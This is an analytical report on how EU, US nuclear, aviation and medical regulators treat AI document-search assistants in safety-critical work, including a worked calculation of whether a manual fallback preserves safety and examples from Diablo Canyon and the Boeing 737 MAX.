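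The high-risk duties also do not apply yet. Most were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI entered into force six days earlier and postponed them, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, which include some used in critical infrastructure, now start on 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reports. For AI in products already covered by EU safety rules, such as medical devices, Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 August 2028.

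A document assistant at a European power plant may fall outside these duties. In energy supply, the Act's high-risk list covers AI that serves as a safety component, meaning one that directly protects the infrastructure or people, and the Act gives a system that monitors water pressure as an example. A tool that finds old valve reports doesn't do this. Even a tool in a listed area can be exempt if it only does preparatory work and poses no significant risk, and the Act's preamble lists indexing and searching files as examples of such work. Summaries are less clear, because some workers use them only as preparation and others base decisions on them.

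Whether an AI tool counts as high-risk depends heavily on the purpose its vendor states. Under draft European Commission guidance, described in Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, the high-risk duties apply to multi-purpose AI unless the vendor consistently excludes high-risk uses in its technical documents, marketing and contracts. A vendor could therefore keep a document assistant out of the high-risk category by telling customers not to use it for safety decisions, but a busy engineer might still rely on its summaries.

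The draft is stricter about AI in regulated products, where a system can be high-risk because of how it could realistically fail, whatever its stated purpose. Under this approach, a document assistant's classification would depend partly on what happens if a summary omits a temperature condition and a worker follows the summary.

### The NRC's position

In the US, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has no rules written specifically for AI. It began reviewing its existing framework in June 2023, and the Southwest Research Institute produced a study for the review in October 2024. The study covered NRC regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides, which describe acceptable ways to meet the regulations. It found potential gaps in 71 of the guides.

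The largest potential conflicts between AI use and regulations involve actions that the rules expect humans to perform. Most regulations require an action without specifying who or what performs it. This makes it easier for a plant to give the task to AI, but it also means those regulations don't require people to remain able to do it.

The study left open whether AI systems should have a switch that returns control to human operators, and whether training should cover only the controls that humans still operate. If training were limited this way, staff would stop practising a task as soon as AI took it over, and would be least prepared for the work that a fallback requires.

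The study also called for fail-safe designs that detect unusual inputs and abnormal outputs and stop errors from spreading. Such designs would do little about silent failures in a document search. According to The Markup, the study identified "no practical AI standards" from outside bodies that would help to fill the gaps.

As of November 2026, the NRC describes its framework as "generally sufficient", with some areas where more guidance may help. (Its website now calls AI "super intelligence", following an executive order in September, but the NRC says the two terms refer to the same technologies.) A working group had already considered nine options for addressing these possible gaps (Dennis, 2025, *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group*). It preferred guidance documents, ranging from a desk guide for staff to a general regulatory guide on AI. Its four least preferred options included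 writing new regulations and changing nothing. It also observed that without guidance, neither applicants nor reviewers can easily tell whether an application is complete.

Some of the work under way concerns machine learning that monitors the condition of equipment. According to the agenda in NRC's *Data Science and Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Applications Workshops*, a symposium in March 2026 reviewed a draft report on a tabletop exercise about this type of tool. Guidance based on that exercise may be of little use to a plant that wants to know how often its document assistant misses a report.

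US nuclear plants can make many changes without NRC approval, and installing a search tool with no control function appears to be one of them. A plant needs approval if a change alters the technical specifications in its licence, or if it affects the plant or procedures described in its safety analysis and crosses certain thresholds, such as more than a minimal increase in the frequency of an accident. Installing a search tool normally does neither. Asked about Diablo Canyon, Trey Lauderdale of Atomic Canyon told The Markup that he "wouldn't claim we have an official relationship with the NRC", but that the company briefed the agency because "surprises are bad".

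The NRC's other rules still apply to the work people do with the tool. For example, someone other than the original designer must check a safety-related design. This protects against many individual mistakes, but not if both people rely on the same incomplete search. The NRC's existing review criteria for computer-based procedures in control rooms are much more explicit about fallbacks and call for a paper backup.

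### Aviation and the test of reliance

Europe's aviation regulator, EASA, offers a better way to decide which tools need approval. In a September paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) proposes that the effort spent proving a tool safe should depend on how much people rely on it. If they fully and independently verify its outputs, the tool may not need qualification, a formal demonstration that it is fit for its purpose. If they rely on an output in safety-related work without such verification, the tool should be qualified.

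Under this principle, the same product can need qualification for one use but not for another. An airline engineer who uses an assistant to find a maintenance procedure, then reads the current revision, has verified the important part of the result. If the engineer uses the assistant to establish that a part has never failed before, the only full check is a manual search, which cancels the time saved. The tool can therefore save time on this kind of task only if it is qualified.

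Operators may also overstate how much their workers verify. People rarely open sources unless they have to, so a manual's instruction to "verify all outputs" is weak evidence that workers do so. A regulator applying this principle should ask for records of what workers checked.

EASA also states that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough unless the role is clear and workable, with training, alerts, and the means to override the system and recover. One question it suggests for regulators is whether the expected role is realistic in abnormal as well as normal conditions. Asking this at NATS could have exposed the shortage of trained staff and terminals. In *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, Waller lists the "risk of de-skilling" among the subjects of an ethics-based assessment and moves over-reliance to the work on human factors.

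These ideas are not yet binding rules. In November 2025, EASA published its first proposed specifications for extending the AI Act's high-risk requirements to aviation. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026 and apply them to particular areas of aviation. EASA did not include the second proposal in its September list of recent work.

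### Medical software and independent review

US medical regulation has a similar test, but it concerns whether a doctor can check the software, not whether the doctor does. Since 2016, US law has excluded some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the exclusion. To be excluded, software has to meet four criteria, the fourth of which is that doctors can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

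Lawyers disagree about how much the FDA's January 2026 guidance on clinical decision support software relaxes the rules. The 2022 version counted automation bias and urgent decisions against software under the third criterion, which covers support for a professional's decisions. JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* says that removing this discussion expands what unregulated software can do. But the National Law Review points out that the FDA now considers the level of automation and the urgency of the decision under the fourth criterion. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) says the changes are not a fundamental shift towards deregulation. The FDA seems to have mostly moved these concerns rather than dropped them. The fourth criterion is a sensible place for them, because a doctor with two minutes to act can't review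 much, however good the citations are.

The test works less well for summaries, because a doctor can review the basis for every statement in a summary and still not learn what it left out. JD Supra's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator* includes summarising patient data among the functions that may fall outside device regulation. The guidance also doesn't require a fallback, because it is meant to show software makers which products the FDA regulates, not how hospitals should work without them.

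### What the rules leave out

| Rule or guidance | Fallback exists | Someone can trigger it | Staff training | Test of the manual work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint guidance, voluntary | Yes | Yes | Manual skills and checks on the AI | No |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems only | Backup plans are optional | Yes | Overseeing the AI | No |
| NRC, AI document tools | No specific rule | No specific rule | No specific rule | No specific rule |
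| EASA's 2026 paper, not binding | Means of recovery | Means to override | Yes | No |
| FDA's 2026 guidance | No | No | No | No |

The last column shows the most serious gap. An operator could follow every AI rule in the table without finding out whether its staff can do the work by hand before the deadline. General emergency exercises may reveal some problems, but they are unlikely to include a search for 15 years of valve reports.

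None of these rules sets a minimum recall for document tools either. CISA comes closest by telling operators to understand how often an AI system raises false alarms and how often it misses something, but that advice is for AI connected to physical equipment. A plant can buy a document assistant with published figures for how well it ranks results, and no rule requires anyone to measure how many relevant reports it misses.

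A tool's use can also change after the operator has classified it. Workers may start by opening every document the tool finds and end up reading only the summaries. The software is the same, so nothing prompts a new review. The operator could look for this change by checking its logs for how often workers open the documents.

Logs may not be kept long enough to trace past work affected by a fault. The AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to keep automatic logs for at least six months, unless other laws provide otherwise. If a plant discovers after two years that its index was missing some failure reports, it can use six months of logs to identify only the most recent work that relied on the index.

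### The case against stricter rules

Stricter rules for document tools could make work less safe if the old method is worse. In the lawsuit that Blair and Maron studied, keyword searches found only about a fifth of the relevant documents. If approval for a better search tool takes a year, workers spend that year missing reports that the tool would have found. Requiring approval for every update would cause a similar problem, because operators would keep older models for longer, and older models seem to produce more fabricated information. Workers who find the approved tool too limited might also paste their questions into a public chatbot, where the operator has no logs and no control over the sources.

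Regulators also have limited time, and an NRC reviewer who spends a month on a search tool can't spend it on software that controls equipment. Heather Moreno, a county supervisor near Diablo Canyon, made a similar distinction when she told The Markup that the tool seemed "a good first step" because the plant would not use it for operations. Lauderdale called the industry's caution a "natural buffer" against dangerous uses, though he also wanted regulation for applications that introduce risk.

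Critics of nuclear AI are mostly concerned with uses other than search, and neither of the two critiques below shows that a plant should need permission to install a better search engine. Guerra and Khlaaf, writing for the AI Now Institute, warn that even a tiny mistake in the licensing process could have catastrophic consequences. They object to using language models to write licensing documents and to political pressure for faster approvals. The Fierce Network opinion piece *Unregulated nuclear AI is here* focuses on AI in live reactor operations. It quotes a former head of the UK's National Nuclear Laboratory who called an analyst's lack of concern "dangerous".

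The argument for leaving document tools unregulated is strongest when workers read what the tools find, and much weaker when a safety decision depends on a summary or a complete list. A regulator could regulate the task instead of the tool. Plants could adopt search software freely, but a safety-related decision that depends on a complete list would require an independent search. The plant would also have to show each year that its staff can complete such a search by hand within the time available. Nuclear plants already classify their equipment by its importance to safety, which would give them a starting point for deciding which searches these requirements should cover.

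## Does a fallback preserve safety?

The argument that document tools need no special rules rests on the assumption that a worker who stops using one is as safe as before the plant bought it. That assumption is plausible for some tasks and false for others, and a short calculation shows why.

### Why the tool might only help

An AI document tool gives workers a faster way to find information and leaves the old one in place. Workers can always choose the old method, so the tool should never leave anyone worse off.

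The old method also had serious faults. In Blair and Maron's study, lawyers using keyword search found only about a fifth of the relevant documents. Before the tool arrived, plant workers presumably skipped some searches that would have taken too long, and a fair comparison has to include those.

A plant's safety also doesn't depend on a single search. Engineers review each other's work, crews test equipment after a repair, and automatic systems can shut the reactor down regardless of what anyone has read.

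The Diablo Canyon Independent Safety Committee has reached a similar view. The Markup reported that the committee had no safety concerns after visits in December 2024 and January 2025, though the tool then searched only public regulatory records. The committee took up the plant's current and future uses of AI again in October 2025, according to an agenda in *The Diablo Canyon Independent Safety Committee meets locally*, a notice from Mothers for Peace, a group that opposes the plant.

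By then workers had been using the tool regularly for about two months. According to KCBX's *PG&E reports on Diablo Canyon's future to an independent safety committee* (2026), Richard McWhorter, a consultant to the committee, saw a demonstration in December 2025. He reported in February that people still made the decisions and validated what the tool found. He had no significant safety concerns but advised the committee to review the plans frequently, because the technology could affect the safety of the plant's operations.

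The committee knows the plant and doesn't sell the software, so its finding deserves some weight. But a demonstration shows only that workers can validate results, not how often they do it on an ordinary day.

### Four premises

Having two routes protects workers only if they know when to take the older one. The argument depends on four premises:

1. Workers notice when the tool's result is wrong or incomplete.
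2. They can still do the work by hand about as well as before.
3. They have enough time to do it.
4. Their check is independent of the tool.

Staff will know that a tool has failed if it goes down, but they often don't notice when it fails silently, as the experiments on automation bias suggest. It is uncertain whether they would still be able to search documents well by hand, because the studies of skill loss come from other kinds of work. Even staff who know the manual procedure may be unable to keep up with the workload. At NATS, they could enter less than a tenth of the flight plans.

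The fourth is the easiest to overlook. Even a colleague who searches separately is no independent check if both people use the same tool.

### The arithmetic

The comparison needs four numbers:

- e is the chance that the tool makes a consequential error on a task.
- d is the chance that the worker notices the error.
- m is the chance that the manual procedure fails today.
- q is the chance that it failed before the plant had the tool.

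With the tool, a task can go wrong in two ways. Either the worker doesn't notice the error, or the worker notices it and the manual procedure then fails:

failure with the tool = e × [(1 − d) + d × m]

The tool and its fallback preserve safety if the result is no higher than q. Suppose that e is 5%, d is 60%, m is 3% and q is 2% (all invented values). Then:

failure with the tool = 5% × [0.40 + 0.60 × 0.03] = 2.09%

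That is slightly worse than the old 2%. To break even, workers would have to notice about 62% of the errors:

break-even d = (1 − q / e) / (1 − m) = (1 − 0.4) / 0.97 ≈ 62%

The next table keeps e at 5% and varies the other two numbers. Any result above 2% is worse than the old method.

| Errors noticed (d) | Manual procedure fails 3% of the time | 10% of the time | 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
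| 0% | 5.00% | 5.00% | 5.00% |
| 30% | 3.55% | 3.65% | 3.95% |
| 60% | 2.09% | 2.30% | 2.90% |
| 90% | 0.64% | 0.95% | 1.85% |
| 100% | 0.15% | 0.50% | 1.50% |

If workers notice 90% of errors, the plant is safer than before even when the manual procedure has become very unreliable. If they notice only 30%, no amount of manual skill can make it safer than before, because the unnoticed errors alone cause failures in 3.5% of tasks. Manual skill matters most when everyone knows that the tool has failed (bottom row). In that case, failures become ten times as common if the manual procedure's failure rate rises from 3% to 30% as skills decay.

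A d of 60% may be optimistic for summaries. If workers open the source for a fifth of summaries, as in the earlier example, d is 16% and the failure rate is about 4.2%, more than double the old rate.

The chance of noticing is also an average over very different kinds of failure. Suppose that three-fifths of the tool's failures are outages, which everybody notices, and the rest are silent failures, which nobody notices. Then d is 60%, as in the first example. If the vendor eliminates every outage, e falls to 2% and d falls to zero, but the failure rate falls only from 2.09% to 2.00%. The outages caused little of the danger because the fallback already dealt with them.

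The old failure rate matters as much as anything about the fallback. If manual searching used to fail on 10% of tasks, a tool that errs on 5% halves the failures even if nobody notices a single error. If the old rate was 1%, workers would have to notice about 82% of the tool's errors to keep the failure rate from rising. Few operators are likely to have measured the old rate, and without it they can't show that the tool preserved safety.

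### When workers reject a correct result

The formula assumes that workers switch only when the tool is wrong. They will sometimes distrust a correct result, do the work by hand and get a worse one. If f is the chance that a worker rejects a correct result, this adds:

extra failures = (1 − e) × f × m

If f is 10% and the other values stay the same, the extra failures come to about 0.3% of tasks. The total rises to about 2.4%, and the rate of noticing needed to break even rises from 62% to 68%.

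Telling workers to be more suspicious of an AI tool will probably lead them to catch more of its errors but also reject more of its correct results. Whether that helps depends on how reliable the manual procedure is. Suppose the tool is wrong 5% of the time, and a campaign raises the share of errors workers notice from 60% to 80% but also the share of correct results they reject from zero to 10%. If the manual procedure fails 3% of the time, total failures fall from 2.1% to 1.4%. If it fails 30% of the time, they rise from 2.9% to about 5%. Encouraging suspicion can therefore increase failures at a plant where manual skills have decayed.

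Some researchers who study control rooms argue that human intervention can do harm whenever the automated support is reliable enough, because people add delays and errors of their own. The formula supports this. If the tool errs on only 0.1% of tasks and the other values stay the same, the failure rate is 0.1% for workers who never intervene and about 0.34% for workers who use the fallback. Nearly all of the 0.34% comes from workers replacing correct results with wrong ones.

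This is a good argument against casually overriding a tool that has proved itself, but an operator can't use it until it has measured the tool's error rate on its own records. The harm also occurs only if the worker discards the tool's result. In a search, the worker can keep both lists and read every report that appears on either, so a needless manual search takes extra time but doesn't remove any reports. In a diagnosis, however, a crew with two incompatible explanations of a pump fault usually has to act on one of them.

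### What the formula leaves out

The manual failure rate in the formula must be the rate on tasks the tool got wrong, which are probably harder than average. A faint scan or an obsolete equipment name can make both methods fail. If the manual procedure fails on 3% of all searches but on 30% of those the tool gets wrong, the right figure for the example is 2.90%, not 2.09%.

Noticing also depends partly on manual skill. An engineer who knows how the plant files its pump reports is more likely to notice that one is missing, so losing that knowledge lowers d as well as raising m. The table understates the damage because it changes one while holding the other fixed.

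The formula counts all failures equally, although a wrong time limit for a safety pump is much more serious than a late answer about a spare part. A tool could make fewer errors than people and still be more dangerous if its errors were worse. The formula also describes only one task at a time. People who can search in seconds will search more often, so the number of errors may rise even as the error rate falls. Whether that is bad depends on what they would have done otherwise, since an engineer who used to guess may be better off with an answer that is right 95% of the time.

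The biggest omission is what happens after the search. If later checks stop nine failures in ten with or without the tool, the tool's relative effect stays the same. But the tool can weaken those checks. Suppose a reviewer who looks up the records separately catches 90% of an engineer's mistakes, reducing a 2% failure rate to 0.2%. If both people then use the assistant, the engineer's failure rate might halve to 1%, but a reviewer who sees the same incomplete list may catch only half of the remaining failures. The failure rate after review would then rise to 0.5%, two and a half times the old rate.

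Nuclear engineers use the term common-cause failure for one fault that disables several protections at once. The NRC's *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024) explains how the agency's staff assess such failures in the digital systems that control and protect reactors. A plant relies on successive layers of defence, and an accident has to get through all of them. Redundant systems can fail together if they run identical software, share resources or have a dependency that nobody has identified. Adding another copy doesn't protect against a shared software fault, so designers keep systems independent and have them do the same job in different ways.

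The same reasoning applies to people who approve a repair after reading the same summary from a document assistant, although the assistant doesn't protect a reactor in this sense and the NRC didn't write the guidance for it.

### How much credit engineers give to people

Safety engineers have long had to decide how much to trust a person to rescue a failed system. Chemical plants often use layer-of-protection analysis, which multiplies the frequency of an initial fault by the chance that each independent safeguard fails. Analysts usually assume that a worker's response to an alarm fails at least one time in ten, so it reduces the estimated risk at most tenfold. If a faulty valve would overfill a tank once in ten years, an alarm and a trained worker can lower the estimate to once in a hundred years, even if the worker has never missed an alarm.

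A worker's response gets even limited credit as a safeguard only if the worker has a clear signal, a known response and enough time to carry it out. The signal must also not depend on the equipment that failed. For example, if the sensor that caused an overfill also triggers the alarm, the worker's response gets no credit.

The fallback in the first example fails 41.8% of the time after a tool error, so it reduces risk by a factor of about 2.4, well short of ten. Workers would have to notice about 93% of the errors to achieve a tenfold reduction. In an outage, the same manual procedure would reduce risk by a factor of 33, though the usual limit would cap the credit at a factor of ten. An analyst following these rules should give the fallback no credit when a report is missing and nothing signals its absence.

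The NRC uses a more detailed method when a plant wants to rely on its control-room crew to back up a digital protection system. The central requirement is that the time available must exceed the time required. NRC (2016) sets out four phases:

1. The plant analyses how long the crew has and how long the manual actions should take.
2. People who didn't do that analysis check it with experienced crew members. If the margin is small, such as less than 30 minutes, they use at least two methods.
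3. All the plant's crews perform the actions in real time on a simulator that reproduces their control room.
4. The plant monitors the crews' ability over the long term, without having to repeat the full test.

The third phase has two time limits. The crews' average time must not exceed the estimate from the first phase, and each crew's time plus a safety margin must fit within the time available. Suppose the crew has 60 minutes, the estimate is 35 minutes and the margin is 15 minutes (invented values). Five crews take 28, 30, 33, 36 and 46 minutes. Their average of 34.6 minutes meets the first limit, but the slowest crew needs 61 minutes with the margin, so the plan fails. The plant would then have to change its design, and if no manual plan works, the NRC tells it to consider automation.

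A small margin between the time available and the time needed is risky because both are estimates. According to a 2014 NRC notice, one request in the comments on a draft was for more guidance on this uncertainty. For manual actions after a fire, the NRC expects timed demonstrations in which people carry out the actions as far as possible. A US standard on response times, ANSI/ANS 58.8, sets the minimum time a plant's design must allow before an analysis can take credit for the crew's actions, partly to avoid overburdening the crew, according to its GlobalSpec catalogue entry.

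None of this guidance covers document assistants, but a plant could use the same method in its search drills. The plant should time everyone who might have to search by hand, because the slowest searcher may be the one on duty during an outage.

The NRC's policy for digital protection systems also calls for displays and manual controls that are independent of the software, so a crew can see that the reactor needs attention even when the software has failed. This part of the method is hard to transfer, because an engineer with an incomplete list of valve reports has no such display. A good result in a timed search therefore measures m and shows that the engineer can meet the deadline, but it doesn't measure d.

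### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX shows the danger of untested assumptions about a fallback. Boeing gave the aircraft a control system called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. The original design relied on a single sensor. Boeing assumed in its safety assessment that if MCAS activated wrongly, pilots would recognise the problem and correct it within seconds, using an existing procedure for a runaway stabiliser (the movable surface on the tail). MCAS contained no AI, but its fallback also relied on people taking over by hand.

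In October 2018 a faulty sensor reading activated MCAS on a Lion Air flight, and the crew lost control. In March 2019 the same thing happened on an Ethiopian Airlines flight. The two crashes killed 346 people.

The US National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing had tested pilots' responses to the moving stabiliser without simulating the sensor fault itself. In the accidents, the bad sensor also set off a stall warning that shook the control column, along with alerts about conflicting airspeed and altitude readings, so the pilots had several apparent problems to sort out. The Lion Air crew also had no description of MCAS in their manuals. A 2020 report by a US House committee added that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012 and had judged the result catastrophic.

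The manual procedure worked for one of the three crews. The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew had the same fault on the same aircraft, with an off-duty pilot also in the cockpit. They switched off the electric motor that moved the stabiliser and landed safely. The crew that crashed the next day did not start the procedure. The Ethiopian crew switched off the motor, but apparently could not turn the manual wheel against the air forces at their speed. They restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

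Boeing and the US regulator addressed this with software changes as well as better training. Pilots now have to train for the fault in a simulator. The revised software compares two sensors, activates only once for each event and can't overpower a pilot pulling on the control column. These changes make a wrong activation less likely and easier to survive, so less depends on what a pilot does in the first few seconds.

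A document search is far less dangerous, since it doesn't move a control surface and an engineer usually has hours to think. The accidents are therefore weak evidence of how often a search tool will cause harm. But they show that a written procedure and competent staff aren't enough reason to assume people will respond as expected, and that a test should include the confusion a real failure creates. For a document assistant, that would mean giving an engineer a plausible but incomplete answer during other work, without saying that the tool is being tested.

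### Uses beyond search

Even a sound calculation for document search applies only while workers use the tool for that purpose. Kneese doubted that generative AI at the plant would "stop there". Dawn Addis, who represents the area in the California State Assembly, told The Markup that many questions about safety, oversight and jobs remained unanswered, and called for guardrails. State senator Scott Wiener welcomed help with everyday efficiency but urged caution about "broader AI decision-making".

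In 2025 Lauderdale, the chief executive of Atomic Canyon, said there was "no way in hell" he wanted AI running his nuclear plant "right now", and he expected that to hold for a very long time. By October 2026 his position had, if anything, hardened. He told IEEE Spectrum that machines shouldn't make decisions that could affect a plant's operation, as IT之家 reports. He also told Axios that the technology is meant to help workers do more, never to replace them.

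The critics and the developer are partly talking about different things. Lauderdale rules out AI that makes operating decisions. Kneese worries about every step between a search engine and AI of that kind, and Lauderdale has said the company will take some of those steps. He told The Markup that as trust in the product grows, the company will "pick other non-risky activities" one by one.

The planned troubleshooting assistant is such a step. NEI Magazine says a restricted pilot will test its diagnostic safety and logic first. A pilot is the right way to start because the numbers from document search don't carry over to diagnosis. The error rate may be higher, and the errors are probably harder to notice, even with citations. The deadline is also likely to be shorter when equipment has just failed.

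Others expect or want AI to do more. *Nuclear Power for AI, AI for Nuclear Power*, in Communications of the ACM, quotes Simay Akar, a senior member of the engineering society IEEE, who expects AI to play a greater role in nuclear operations. 404 Media reported on a presentation whose speaker estimated that people would intervene in less than 5% of normal operations. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute called this part of "a concerted effort to move away from humans in the loop". If people intervened that rarely, a manual fallback would be at its weakest, because they would have little practice and little reason to expect a failure.

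Expansion "as we gain more trust" is also risky because the trust may come from workers not noticing errors. Suppose two plants each ask their assistant 400 important questions, and it gets 20 wrong at each. Workers at the first plant notice 12 of the errors, and those at the second notice four. The second plant records fewer errors, so its managers will probably be readier to give the tool more to do, even though 16 errors went undetected there, twice as many as at the first. Before extending the tool to a new task, a plant should therefore count the tool's errors with separate manual searches rather than rely on the number of complaints.
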